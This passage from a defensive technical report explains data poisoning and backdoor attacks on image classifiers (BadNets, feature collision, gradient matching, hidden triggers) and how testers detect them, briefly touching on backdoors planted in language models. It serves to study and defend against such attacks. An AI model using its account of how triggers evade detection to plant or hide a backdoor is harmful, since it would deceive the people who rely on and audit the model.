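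The attacker has to know in advance what that input will look like. Cinà and colleagues found that many attacks depend on this knowledge even when their inventors don't mention it. Attackers can't know in advance the exact light and angle at which a camera will photograph a ship, so some optimise against a set of likely views and hope the attack also works on the real one.

Neither clean performance nor per-class errors will reveal the attack. If the attacker's chosen photograph happens to be among 1,000 test pictures, getting it wrong lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The attack success rate on that photograph may be 100%, but the tester would have to know which photograph to try.

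Matthew Jagielski and colleagues extended the attack from one input to a subgroup of inputs with shared features. A subgroup attack is better suited to a battlefield, since an enemy would rather hide a type of vehicle than one photograph of it, but it is also easier to detect. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 test pictures show trucks with a crane and the model gets all of them wrong. Overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points, which a busy tester could overlook, but anyone who breaks the results down by vehicle type will see that accuracy on crane trucks is zero. The attack worked better on some subgroups than on others.

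### Backdoors with changed labels

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the classic demonstration of a backdoor attack. In its scenario, a buyer sends out a network's design and training data, and accepts the trained model that comes back if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed level. The attacker has to plant a backdoor in a model that still passes this test, without ever seeing the validation set.

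Gu and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why a backdoor is feasible. An attacker free to choose the design could build two networks, one to do the job and one to detect the trigger, and let the trigger detector overrule the other. The buyer has fixed the design, so a single set of parameters has to perform both functions, and training on a poisoned dataset is enough to achieve this. Gu's team built a traffic-sign detector that read stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%.

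The backdoor also survived retraining for a new task, recognizing Swedish traffic signs, where the model did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. A buyer who adapts somebody else's model can thus inherit a backdoor that wasn't designed for the new task, and it may reduce accuracy on triggered inputs generally instead of producing one fixed wrong answer.

The model learns a shortcut from trigger to label. To plant this shortcut through the data alone, the attacker must be able to change both pictures and labels. To use it, the attacker must also get the trigger into the deployed model's input. The trigger can be a patch in a corner, a faint pattern blended into the whole picture, a slight warping of the picture, or an object that belongs in the scene, such as sunglasses in a face-recognition system. With physical objects, the attacker also has to deal with light, distance and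 angle, which aren't a problem for a digital patch.

A tester who has the trigger sees a distinctive pattern. The model assigns pictures of all kinds to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is present, but classifies the same pictures correctly without it.

### Label flips and backdoors compared

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two changed-label attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothes. Both datasets contain 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images in ten classes. The study used 8,000 images from each for training and 2,000 for testing.

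They trained three standard classifiers. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) give each class a score by adding up weighted pixel values, while a random forest takes the combined verdict of 100 decision trees. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. In the label-flipping runs, they gave randomly selected images a random wrong label. In the backdoor runs, they put a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of the selected images and relabelled them as class 0. At 20% the results were these:

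| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy, no poison | After label flipping | After backdoor poisoning | Attack success rate of the backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.0% | 98.7% |
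| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 70.7% | 73.4% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 100% |

Label flipping lowered the accuracy of the two linear models by five to seven points. The backdoor lowered logistic regression's accuracy by less than one point, yet it worked on almost every stamped image. Even at a lower poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate on MNIST was 98.6%, and logistic regression scored 90.1% on clean images, the same as without poison.

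Some models didn't follow the average pattern. Label flipping never lowered the random forest's accuracy by more than 0.75 points, or 15 of the 2,000 test images, and the loss didn't grow steadily with the poisoning rate. The backdoor lowered the linear SVM's accuracy by 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST. So a drop in accuracy, or the lack of one, doesn't establish whether labels were flipped. The random forest also had the best clean accuracy of the three models on both datasets and was about as easy to backdoor as a model can be, so choosing the most accurate model doesn't protect against backdoors.

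The linear models learned this trigger so well because the white square always changes the same nine pixels. It therefore adds the same amount to the class 0 score of every image whose corner was black. Training only has to make that amount large enough for class 0 to outscore every other class. The corner is normally black in handwritten digits, so the weights on those nine pixels hardly affect ordinary images.

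For the same reason, the percentages carry over poorly to the field, where a truck filmed from a moving drone won't keep its painted diamond on the same nine pixels. Khan and Abusaqer used no neural networks, ran everything with a single random seed, and poisoned far more of the data than most attackers could. They didn't report errors for each class, or how often the clean models classified stamped images as class 0, which a tester needs to know before blaming poison for the result. Their study is good evidence that clean accuracy can be a poor guide to attack success, even in simple models. Experiments on pictures of vehicles, such as one by the Dutch research organisation TNO, are a better source of estimates of how often an attack would work on military vehicles.

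### Poison with labels that look correct

Changed labels make an attack easier to detect, because anyone who looks at a military truck labelled "civilian" can see that the label is wrong. In *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Ali Shafahi and colleagues showed how to poison a model without changing any labels.

Their attack relies on how developers commonly reuse image models. Most of the network serves as a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and the developer trains only a final layer that assigns classes on the basis of those numbers. The attacker looks for a small change δ that makes this quantity small:

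‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖², with δ below a set limit

Here φ is the feature extractor, z is the target picture the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and x is an ordinary picture from the class the attacker wants the model to put z in. The double bars denote the distance between the two lists of numbers.

Suppose that z shows a gun truck and x a delivery van. The attacker alters the van's pixels until the extractor produces nearly the same numbers for it as for the gun truck. An annotator sees a van and correctly labels it "civilian". When the developer trains the final layer, the layer learns to associate those numbers with "civilian", so it is likely to classify the gun truck as civilian too. Researchers call this feature collision.

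The attacker does not need access to the labels, but must know the target picture and the feature extractor, or a close copy of the extractor. If the developer retrains the extractor too, it may no longer represent the two pictures similarly. Later attackers therefore built their poison against several networks at once, or used gradient matching. In gradient matching, the attacker alters pictures so that the training step they cause points in the same direction as a step that would make the model misread the target. Each time the developer trains on these pictures, the model moves towards misreading the target, even if it started from random parameters.

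Backdoors can have correct labels too. In one method, the attacker slightly distorts pictures so that their real content is harder to learn from, then adds a patch, which becomes the easier clue to the label. In the hidden-trigger method, the patch doesn't appear in the training data, so checking every picture for suspicious markings could turn up nothing. The attacker instead makes clean-looking training pictures that nearly match patched pictures in feature space, and shows the patch only after deployment.

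These attacks look the same to someone testing a finished model as their counterparts that use false labels. Performance on clean inputs holds up, and the errors appear only on the target or the triggered inputs. The two kinds of attack differ in how often they work.

### How well the attacks work outside their own experiments

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested attacks from the literature under the same conditions. They first repeated the original experiments as faithfully as they could, with 100 trials each, and got high success rates. Then they changed one thing at a time.

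In their original settings, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and the convex polytope attack, a variant that surrounds the target with several poisoned pictures, succeeded in 88%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the models with the usual optimiser and routine random flips and crops of the pictures, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. Both rates were below 20% against a network of a different design from the one the attacker had used. Mirroring the target picture cut feature collision's success rate to 7%, so the attack poses little threat in the field, where a target such as a truck may face either way.

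They also found problems with the original evidence. The original tests of the two attacks used only 30 and 50 trials per experiment, mostly on fixed pairs of classes, although success varied greatly between pairs. Some pictures meant to look natural were visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable cat.

In the benchmark, the attacker can change each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. In the tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker can alter 1% of the training pictures.

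| Attack | Original setting | Only final layer trained, network known | Only final layer trained, network unknown | Whole network trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | not repeated | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not repeated | not tested | not tested | 26% |
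| Backdoor with correct labels | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Most of the figures in the last column are so low that a clean model's ordinary mistakes could account for much of them. The newer attacks were more effective. Bullseye polytope, a refinement of convex polytope, succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the feature extractor, and 100% of the time on TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes. Gradient matching succeeded in about a quarter of trials with full training. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that some recent methods posed a practical threat, though many of the methods did not.

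They also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoning rate at 1%, and found no consistent trend in the attacks' success. The percentage of poisoned data is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker needs against image models. Souly and colleagues later found the same for language models.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object to judging attacks by their average success rate. They used gradient matching on 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10 and tried to make models misclassify each one as each of the other nine classes, with eight training runs per attempt. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attempts succeeded in every run and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

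That average is three times the 26% in the benchmark, for the same attack on the same dataset at the same poisoning rate. In the benchmark, the attacker knew one network, and Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged the results over three. Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the network's design and how the developer trains it, and they trained for 40 passes over the data instead of 200. They also report a figure for planes only. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes to the gap, so a 79% success rate for gradient matching is hard to interpret without these conditions.

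Xu and colleagues suspected that a picture is easy to poison if a clean model wavers over it. They trained 100 clean models, checked each after all 40 passes, and computed

EPA = number of correct answers ÷ 4,000

for every test picture. EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and 94% on the 50 with the lowest. A model's final confidence was no substitute. In one test, two groups of pictures both had an average confidence above 99.8%, yet the attack succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other.

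They recommend judging attacks by their success on the pictures that are hardest to attack, which is the right test of an attack's power. For defence, they advise protecting pictures with low EPA, because a defender's worst case is the picture that is easiest to attack. A tester who can train clean reference models could also rank inputs by EPA to decide which to examine first.

The ranking is rough, though. Across 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was −0.51 for bullseye polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching. On TinyImageNet, the pictures with the lowest EPA were often the hardest to poison, which Xu and colleagues attribute to having too few examples per class, a shortage that is also common in military datasets. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of picture and false label they studied, the clean model already gave the attacker's answer,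 so an attack's success rate is meaningful only when compared with the clean model's rate on the same inputs.

The doubts about reported success rates are reassuring mainly about outsiders who can add pictures but not change labels. The benchmark covers attacks that keep the pictures looking natural, and Xu and colleagues leave out backdoors. An insider who can change labels doesn't need to know the network, and the simple attacks in *BadNets* and in Khan and Abusaqer's study worked reliably. The doubts also matter to testers who poison a model themselves to see whether their test can detect it. If the labels look correct, the poisoning may not have worked, so testers need to measure the attack success rate on that model before concluding that their test missed something.

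| Family | Clean performance | Per-class errors | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General degradation | Usually falls below the reference model, but some models barely drop | Rise in many classes if the flips are random, in a few if they are directed | Doesn't apply, since there is no chosen input |
| Targeted poisoning of single inputs | Unchanged within sampling error | Unchanged, unless the target is a whole subgroup | Can reach 100%, but only on the chosen input |
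| Backdoor with changed labels | Close to the reference model, sometimes a few points lower | Normal without the trigger; with it, other classes turn into the attacker's class | Often above 95% with the right trigger |
| Backdoor or targeted attack with correct-looking labels | Close to the reference model | Normal except on the target or triggered inputs | From about 1% to 100%, depending on the attack, the target and what the attacker knew about the training |

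## Checking the data before training

A team with the training data can look for poison before training the model it intends to use. It makes sense to start with checks that need only files and records, then examine the examples, and train a trial model only to look for what those checks could have missed.

### Origin records and hashes

The US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide to securing training data. It is meant for defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies recommend that each organisation record where its data came from and log every change in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision. Before each training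 run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and, if that fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

The guidance also relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel produces a different code. If the people who compile a list of web addresses publish a hash for each picture, a developer can discard any download that doesn't match. This protects against attackers who buy lapsed addresses. For Wikipedia, which releases snapshots at known times, the agencies suggest copying pages in random order or freezing edits until reviewers have time to catch malicious ones.

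Pages crawled from the open web have no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest checking for agreement between sites instead, for instance by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. This stops an attacker who controls one site, but it would do less against something like the Pravda network, which has about 150 domains. The agencies advise organisations that can't do the necessary checks not to use crawled data for now. They call filtering data on this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and concede that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for it.

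A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash. In the invented truck example, the contractor's 200 diamond pictures would arrive with valid signatures and matching hashes, because the labels were already false when the contractor signed them. Pictures of a scene that the enemy staged for an honest drone crew would pass too. Origin records become more useful once another check has found a problem. If an auditor finds one diamond truck labelled "civilian", the ledger shows who labelled it and what else that person labelled.

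The agencies also advise buyers to ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data, but a supplier who never checked can honestly do so. Another of their suggestions is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. That should dilute general damage, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest it won't stop a backdoor in a language model.

### Duplicates and labels

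NSA and its partners recommend removing duplicates because they can make a model fit its training data too closely. Removing them also helps testers, because near-copies of one photograph with the wrong label may be a targeted attack, and copies of training pictures in the test set inflate the score. Exact copies share a hash, but cropped or recompressed ones don't, so the team also has to compare pictures by similarity. When two nearly identical pictures have different labels, somebody should look at both.

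To check the labels, the team can ask people who had no part in the original labelling to relabel a random sample. If m of the N pictures have poisoned labels, a sample of n pictures misses all of them with a probability of about

(1 − n/N)^m

With 200 poisoned pictures among 20,000, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the attacker needs only ten, the team has to relabel about 5,200 pictures for the same chance. Finding a wrong label doesn't prove an attack, because honest annotators make mistakes. Wrong labels are more suspicious if they all come from one person and all mark military trucks as civilian.

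Software can help decide which labels people should check. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends confident learning, among other methods. Confident learning compares each label with a model's predictions and ranks the least plausible labels first. But if that model was trained on the attacker's pictures, it will also classify a truck with an orange diamond as civilian, and the false labels will look plausible. Using a model trained on data from another source avoids this problem.

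### Outlier detection and the TNO study

Relabelling can't reveal poison whose labels are correct, and it takes a lot of work when poison is rare. Outlier detection instead looks for pictures that are themselves unusual. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO (2025) first tried to poison a model that recognises military vehicles, then tested outlier detection on pictures of such vehicles.

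The researchers collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and used them to fine-tune two object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it. In 20%, 30% or 40% of the training images, they put a colourful square patch in the top left corner and changed the objects' labels to "military truck". The images measured 320 × 320 pixels and the patches between 10 and 50 pixels a side. The table gives the range of results across nine patch sizes. The F1 score, measured on clean images, combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of real objects that it finds.

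| Detector | Poisoning rate | F1 score on clean images | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% |

In the run with the highest attack success rate, 52.2%, the F1 score on clean images fell from 94.2% to 71.5%, a drop that a developer would notice. Relabelling a random sample of the images would have exposed the attack sooner, because 20% of them were mislabelled and a sample of 14 has a better than 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled image.

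It also isn't clear that the patch did much. Liezenga and colleagues found that in many cases the models misclassified clean images as military trucks about as often as patched ones, or more often. Patch size made no consistent difference either, which is odd if the models were reacting to the patch. The researchers suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors, which would make the attack closer to directed label flipping than to a backdoor. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well a backdoor would work in a military detector. BadDet, the attack they adapted, had reached 48.5% and 75.7% in its original tests on two large sets of everyday photographs, with 30% of the data poisoned.

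Their method for finding the poisoned images, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The method has five steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on clean pictures. The researchers used MS COCO, a large public set of everyday photographs, and found that training on their military images worked no better.
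2. Run some known clean pictures from the dataset under test through it, and measure the reconstruction error at each pixel. For the military set they used 99 pictures.
3. Slide a window of 25 × 25 pixels across each picture, one pixel at a time, and average the error inside it. Each average is a slice error. Fit a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, to all the slice errors.
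4. Find the largest slice error, q, in each suspect picture.
5. Flag the picture if Φ((q − μ)/σ) ≥ t. Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, and t is the threshold, for which they suggest at least 0.95.

A 320 × 320 picture contains nearly 88,000 overlapping slices, and the method compares the worst of them with a distribution of single slices. A threshold of 0.95 therefore does not mean that the method flags 5% of clean pictures, so a team has to measure the false alarm rate on its own clean pictures.

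The researchers report performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military images and 0.965 and 0.970 on two sets of everyday photographs. PAD, the best existing method they ran on the military images, scored 0.902 there but only 0.633 and 0.725 on the everyday sets.

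Half the pictures in each of these tests were poisoned, because every picture appeared once with the patch and once without. AUROC doesn't depend on that share, but the usefulness of an alarm does. If the scores of clean and poisoned pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.941 allows a threshold that catches about 87% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags about 13% of clean ones. In a set of 20,000 pictures, that would give these results:

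| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures | Caught | False alarms | Share of flagged pictures that are poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10,000 | 8,700 | 1,300 | 87% |
| 1% | 200 | 174 | about 2,570 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 17 | about 2,600 | 0.7% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, someone would have to look through about 2,750 flagged pictures to find 174 poisoned ones, and another 26 poisoned pictures would stay in the data. Liezenga and colleagues didn't remove the flagged pictures and retrain, so they don't know whether the attack would still work if the model were trained on the remaining data.

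The patches were also easy to see. Smaller patches were much harder to detect, at least on MS COCO, where AUROC fell to 0.527 for 15-pixel patches and 0.503 for 10-pixel patches. Shrinking the window to 10 pixels raised the score for the smallest patch only to 0.632. The researchers question whether patches that small could affect a model enough to matter. But their highest attack success rate at 30% poisoning, 39.4%, came with the 10-pixel patch, though false labels may explain that result too.

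The researchers who tested AutoDetect don't expect it to work well on poisoned images that don't contain a patch. A tarpaulin over a gun truck, for example, probably wouldn't stand out, because tarpaulins are ordinary objects. In their tests, they pasted the patches in digitally and mostly used pictures taken from the ground, so nobody yet knows how well the method would find a painted marking filmed from a drone.

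### Looking inside a trial model

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also looked for outliers in the pictures themselves, but their statistical method couldn't detect the small marks they used as triggers. They then trained a model on the suspect data and examined its activations, the numbers its layers compute for each picture. A model with a backdoor relies heavily on the trigger, so poisoned and clean pictures differ more in the activations than in the pixels.

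Their method, spectral signatures, works like this:

1. Train a trial model on the suspect data.
2. For every training example x with a given label, record its activations in a late layer, R(x).
3. Subtract the average for that label, R̄.
4. Find v, the direction in which the examples with that label vary most.
5. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which is high if the example lies far from the average in that direction.
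6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model from scratch. If the team assumes at most m poisoned examples in a class, it removes 1.5 × m from every class.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each of its ten classes. They added 500 marked and mislabelled pictures to one class, and the backdoor worked about 90% of the time or more. In their main experiments, the method left at most seven of the 500, and after retraining, marked pictures fooled the model about as rarely as they fooled a clean model. As written, the procedure removes 750 pictures from every class, though only one class contains the 500 poisoned pictures, but accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 92–93%.

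They also proved that the method can separate the two groups if

(distance between the groups' average activations)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, below one half, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The guarantee requires a larger gap between the groups' averages as the poison gets rarer, from about 11σ at 5% poison to about 77σ at 0.1%. The method may still work with smaller gaps.

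In activation clustering, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start the same way, with activations from the last hidden layer. They compress the activations to fewer dimensions and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split each class into two groups. K-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the team still has to decide whether one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues offer three ways to do that:

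- Train a new model without one of the groups and have it classify that group. It should give honest examples their own label, but recognise disguised military trucks as military.
- Compare the sizes of the groups. In their tests, clean classes split roughly in half, while poison formed a smaller group.
- Measure how well separated the groups are with the silhouette score. They suggest treating a class as suspicious above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15.

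A person can then view the suspicious group as a mosaic of small pictures. In one experiment, the mosaic for a group labelled as speed limit signs showed stop signs with yellow notes stuck on them.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, with a white square as the trigger and five training runs per setting.

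| Dataset | Poisoned share of all pictures | Poisoned share of the attacker's target class | AUROC of spectral signatures | Poisoned pictures found by clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
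| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

Both methods failed in the last row, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered pictures. Clustering probably failed because Tamang had set it to ignore any group that made up more than 35% of its class, and here half the class was poisoned. He doesn't explain why spectral signatures failed, but the scoring formula may explain it. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the two groups' averages are a distance D apart, the class average is εD from the clean group's average and (1 − ε)D from the poisoned group's. At 5% poison, the squared distance is 361 times as large for the poisoned group. At 50%, the distances are equal, so the score can't be used to separate the groups.

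These results don't contradict the 2018 experiments, in which 500 pictures made up 9% of the target class and about 1% of the whole dataset. Poison heavy enough to defeat both methods is also easy to find by relabelling, since half the pictures in the class have false labels.

Clustering also raised false alarms in two of Tamang's five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, flagging 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 pictures. A flagged group is therefore a reason to look at the pictures, not proof of poison. Tamang worked alone, used small images and a small network, and didn't test attacks designed to evade the detectors.

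Both methods are weaker against subtle triggers or correct-looking labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends them for quickly sorting through mislabelled poison, but warns that well-made poison with plausible labels can evade them. Spectral signatures found no poisoned pictures in most of the tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), even when the poisoned class was known in advance.

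Poison that one check misses may still show up in another. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the traces that ten attacks left in the pictures, the activations and the model's parameters. No family of attacks left small traces in all three. Some attacks left little trace only because the backdoor hadn't worked.

### Separate partitions and a vote

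*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the damage that poisoned data can do, without trying to detect it. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k separate partitions. The developer trains a model on each partition, and the models vote on every input.

A poisoned example that the attacker adds ends up in one partition, so it can change only one vote. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then r added examples can't change the result as long as

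2r < n₁ − n₂

Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20 that a truck is military. The 60-vote gap makes the answer safe against up to 29 added examples, but not against the contractor's 200, which would reach most of the partitions. To protect against 200, the developer would need a gap of more than 400 votes, and so more than 400 partitions with fewer than 50 pictures each. Models trained on so few pictures are unlikely to be accurate.

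Levine and Feizi's method could guarantee at least half of its test answers against more than 500 added pictures on MNIST's handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improved on this by using each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if the conjecture holds, both methods can come within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may not be much more to gain.

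*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers backdoors as well as attacks without a trigger, provided the attack needs poisoned training data. A sticker that fools clean models will still fool the vote. The guarantee also does not ensure that the answer was correct before any poisoning. It fails if all the models start from the same poisoned pretrained model, because the poison can then affect every vote. For the same reason, combining several models, as the agencies advise, helps most when the models have learned from different data.

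### What a clean result shows

If the checks find nothing, the team can rule out poison only to the extent that its checks would have found it. Let p be the probability, before checking, that the data contain a certain kind of poison, and d the probability that the checks would detect it. After a clean result, the probability that the poison is there is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In this invented example, the probability p of each type of attack is 5% before the checks. If the checks would catch mislabelled pictures with bright patches 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of that attack to about 0.5%. If they would catch poison with correct labels only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers its probability only to about 4.5%.

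Published detection rates are a poor guide to d, because they were measured on other data, often with much heavier poisoning. A team can get a better estimate by planting its own poison in an isolated copy of the dataset, in amounts a real attacker could manage, and counting how often the checks find it. The estimate holds only for attacks similar to those the team planted.

A clean dataset also doesn't guarantee a clean model if the model was first trained on other data. Both of TNO's detectors were pretrained, so even a perfect check of the 1,456 vehicle images would have missed poison from their earlier training. NSA and its partners call for new verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. They add that gradual changes in performance usually indicate distribution shift, while abrupt changes usually indicate an attack. An attacker could evade that rule by feeding in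 false readings slowly or by planting a backdoor that stays dormant.

For each clean result, the team should record the hash of the dataset version it checked, the thresholds it used, and the smallest amount of planted poison its checks could find.

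## Examining a finished model for backdoors

Many buyers must decide whether to trust a model without seeing its training data. They receive only a file of parameters, so they cannot check the data, but they can examine the model itself. This can also catch attacks that do not involve the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, describes one such attack, which plants a backdoor by editing a language model's parameters directly, using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts.

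The buyer should start with two quick checks. The first is a malware scan, because an attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model file and have it run when somebody loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting Backdoored Language Models at Scale* (2026) recommends malware scanners as a first defence against this. The scanners won't find a backdoor, because a backdoor contains no malicious code. The second check is to compare the network's design with the published design it is supposed to follow. Attackers can build hidden behaviour into the design itself, but Reese and colleagues consider this fairly easy to spot, because any departure from a well-known design needs an explanation.

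Researchers mainly use weight analysis or trigger inversion to find a backdoor in a model's parameters. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for a small input change that makes it produce the same output for many different inputs.

### Weight analysis

Weights are the parameters that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects the next, and they make up most of a network. A typical weight analysis has four steps:

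1. Collect many models of the same kind as the suspect, some clean and some with backdoors.
2. Summarise the weights in each layer with a few numbers, such as their minimum, maximum, average and spread. Many teams add the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions.
3. Train a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by these numbers.
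4. Give the classifier the suspect model's numbers.

Collecting the example models is the slow part. With a trained classifier, one TrojAI team examined a whole round of malware detectors in about ten minutes.

A team from the University of California, San Diego, found a simpler method for triggers that send any input to one class. To accept inputs of every kind, that class needs unusually large positive weights in the network's last layer. The team adds up the weights leading to each class and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose that the sums for five vehicle classes are 2.9, 3.1, 3.3, 3.4 and 7.8. Then

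Q = (7.8 − 3.4) / (7.8 − 2.9) = 0.90

The usual 95% limit for five values is 0.71, so the fifth class is suspicious. The sums vary naturally between network designs, so a tester can set a better limit using known models of the same design.

Comparing individual weights is harder, because two networks can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order. Sorting the weights in each layer before comparing them helps with models trained from scratch. For small classifiers of handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards information about where each weight belongs, and in one group of TrojAI image models it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

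If the supplier fine-tuned a public model, the buyer can subtract the public model's weights and examine only what the supplier changed. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection significantly easier. Buyers should therefore ask which public model and version the supplier started from.

Weight analysis works less well on large models. In TrojAI experiments that kept the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection accuracy fell as models grew. A backdoor in a large model can be spread over many tiny changes, and there are also more features to compare, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from. Few buyers can train dozens of large language models. Weight analysis also usually gives only a score, with no trigger that the buyer could test or show to the supplier.

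### Trigger inversion

Bolun Wang and colleagues published the best-known version, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It starts from a few clean pictures and looks for one patch that makes the model assign all of them to a chosen class t. For a picture x, the patched picture is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

Here p is a pattern and m a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each class t, the search looks for the m and p that make this quantity small:

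average loss(model's answer to x′, t) + λ × |m|

|m| is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The calculation resembles training, except that the model's parameters stay fixed and the procedure adjusts the patch.

It normally takes a large patch to make a clean model classify cars, vans and tanks all as civilian trucks. If the model has a backdoor that triggers this label, a small patch is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest patch that works for each class and checks whether one of them is unusually small.

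Suppose a model sorts vehicles into five classes, an attacker has taught it that an orange diamond means "civilian truck", and λ is 0.01. A 14-pixel patch gives a loss of 0.05 for that class, for a total of 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.19. A 170-pixel patch fools the model slightly more reliably, with a loss of 0.02, but its total is 1.72. The search therefore prefers the small patch. The results for all five classes, again invented, are these:

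| Class | Smallest patch found (pixels) | Distance from the median of 172 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 180 | 8 |
| Van | 165 | 7 |
| Civilian truck | 14 | 158 |
| Military truck | 190 | 18 |
| Tank | 172 | 0 |

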